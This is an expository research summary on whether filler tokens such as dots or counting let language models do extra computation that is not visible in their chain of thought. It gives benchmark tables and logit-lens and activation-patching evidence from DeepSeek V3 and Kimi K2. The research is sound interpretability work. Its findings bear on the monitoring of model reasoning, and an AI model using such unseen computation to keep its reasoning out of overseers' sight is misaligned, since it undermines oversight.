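Early language models didn't benefit from filler without special training. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing the chain of thought with dots gave no improvement. Later that year, Goyal and colleagues reported that meaningless "pause" tokens improved results on several benchmarks when models were pretrained with them, but gave mixed results when introduced only in fine-tuning. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers can also learn to use filler such as dots, but they had to train the models for this with examples of reasoning that could be split into parallel parts.

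Greenblatt reported in December 2025 that newer models benefit without such training. On his competition problems, counting to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent. Repeating the problem had the same effect. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. Weaker models usually gained more from repeated problems than from filler. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

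*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* compares 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. These are some of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
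| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 57% | 72% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 62% | 96% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 33% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 12% | 13% | 42% | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 10% | 70% | 69% |

The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but this result is less reliable because the researchers couldn't write the beginning of the model's reply, which gave them less control over what it wrote before the answer. GPT-5.5's result has the same limitation. It solved 99.8 per cent of the arithmetic problems without filler, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.2.

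Training Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning to use filler made it strongly favour certain kinds, such as lists of colours or fruits, but gave it no lasting advantage over answering without filler.

### More computation or just a different prompt?

Language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so filler might help merely as a cue, for example that the problem is hard or that a correct answer is expected, without the model doing any extra computation on the question. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 by changing how the prompt described the filler. The gain depended on the filler being present, and the description made almost no difference.

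Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question didn't help on their tasks. This also supports the computational explanation, because tokens before the question can't attend to it, whereas a general change in the model's behaviour could occur with filler in either place.

Other results are better explained as effects of changing the prompt. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that, for Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without solved examples helped the most with ten examples. The number of extra positions was about the same, so extra positions alone can't explain this. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours reduced multiplication accuracy from about 91 per cent to almost zero, because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers.

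In the most direct test, the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Qwen3-235B still improved on multiplication when given no solved examples. The gain can't have come from computation on the question at those positions, which had no access to it, so it must have another cause, such as the change in the answer's position or in how the model distributes its attention. The same paper cites Shi and colleagues (2025), who reproduced gains from meaningless tokens by adjusting the network's activations directly.

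Both explanations therefore seem true for some models and tasks. Researchers can't tell from a gain in accuracy which one applies, so it helps to look at what the network stores at the filler positions.

### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues did this for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks was to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another was a system of equations, in which the model has to work out a chain of values from numbers in the prompt:

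x → c₁x → y → c₂y → answer

With filler, accuracy on the equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped on a simpler task, adding a number to one fact, but scrambled sequences helped less.

The researchers read the intermediate values with the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer directly into probabilities for output tokens. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number was readable at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model gave a wrong answer, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

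This shows only that the numbers are present, so the researchers also tested whether the answer depends on them. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. This moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of all possible tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. On the equations, the answer rose from 236th to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6 per cent of cases.

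The effect also depends on which filler positions are copied. For the sum of two facts, copying just the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93 per cent of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 had very little effect. A change of prompt style can't explain this, because the filler text is identical in both runs and only the stored information about the question differs.

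The answer still changed completely in only a minority of cases, so the model must also use information from outside the filler. The logit lens only finds values that correspond to words or numbers, so it would miss a computation that the network represents in some other form.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the equations at the answer position, with x appearing in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With filler, the intermediate values and the answer appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote a chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This pattern would be expected if filler adds width and a written chain adds depth, although Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison is visual and covers a single task.

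### Does a gain from filler rule out a lack of depth?

If a model solves a question only with filler tokens, its success proves that its number of layers can be enough for that question, since filler adds no layers. Lack of depth may still have contributed to the failure without filler, because the extra width that filler provides can sometimes make up for missing depth.

Suppose a model has to apply four functions in a row, and each takes one round of lookups. Applying them in order takes four rounds. With enough filler positions, the model can combine the third and fourth functions for every possible input while it is still working on the first two, then look up the answer in the third round. A model with only enough layers for three rounds would therefore fail without filler and succeed with it, though adding enough layers for a fourth round would also solve the problem.

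The order of the values in DeepSeek V3 suggests that the model followed the same chain of steps on the equations with and without filler. A shallower method would probably have skipped or reordered some of them. Filler may simply have made each step more reliable. If so, most of the 30-point gain came from questions for which the model already had enough layers.

Individual questions are much weaker evidence that filler helps than average accuracy is. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, filler turned 9 per cent of the answers from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so about 6 per cent must have gone from right to wrong. Many of the questions that the model solved only with filler were probably ones it could have got right or wrong with or without it.

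When filler doesn't help, that also doesn't show that the problem needs more serial depth than the model has. Filler made no difference when Qwen3 models had to follow four rotations in the A5 test, although their depth should have been enough. Filler helps only if a model has learned to use the extra positions, and Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting as filler even on multiplication, which needs very little serial depth.
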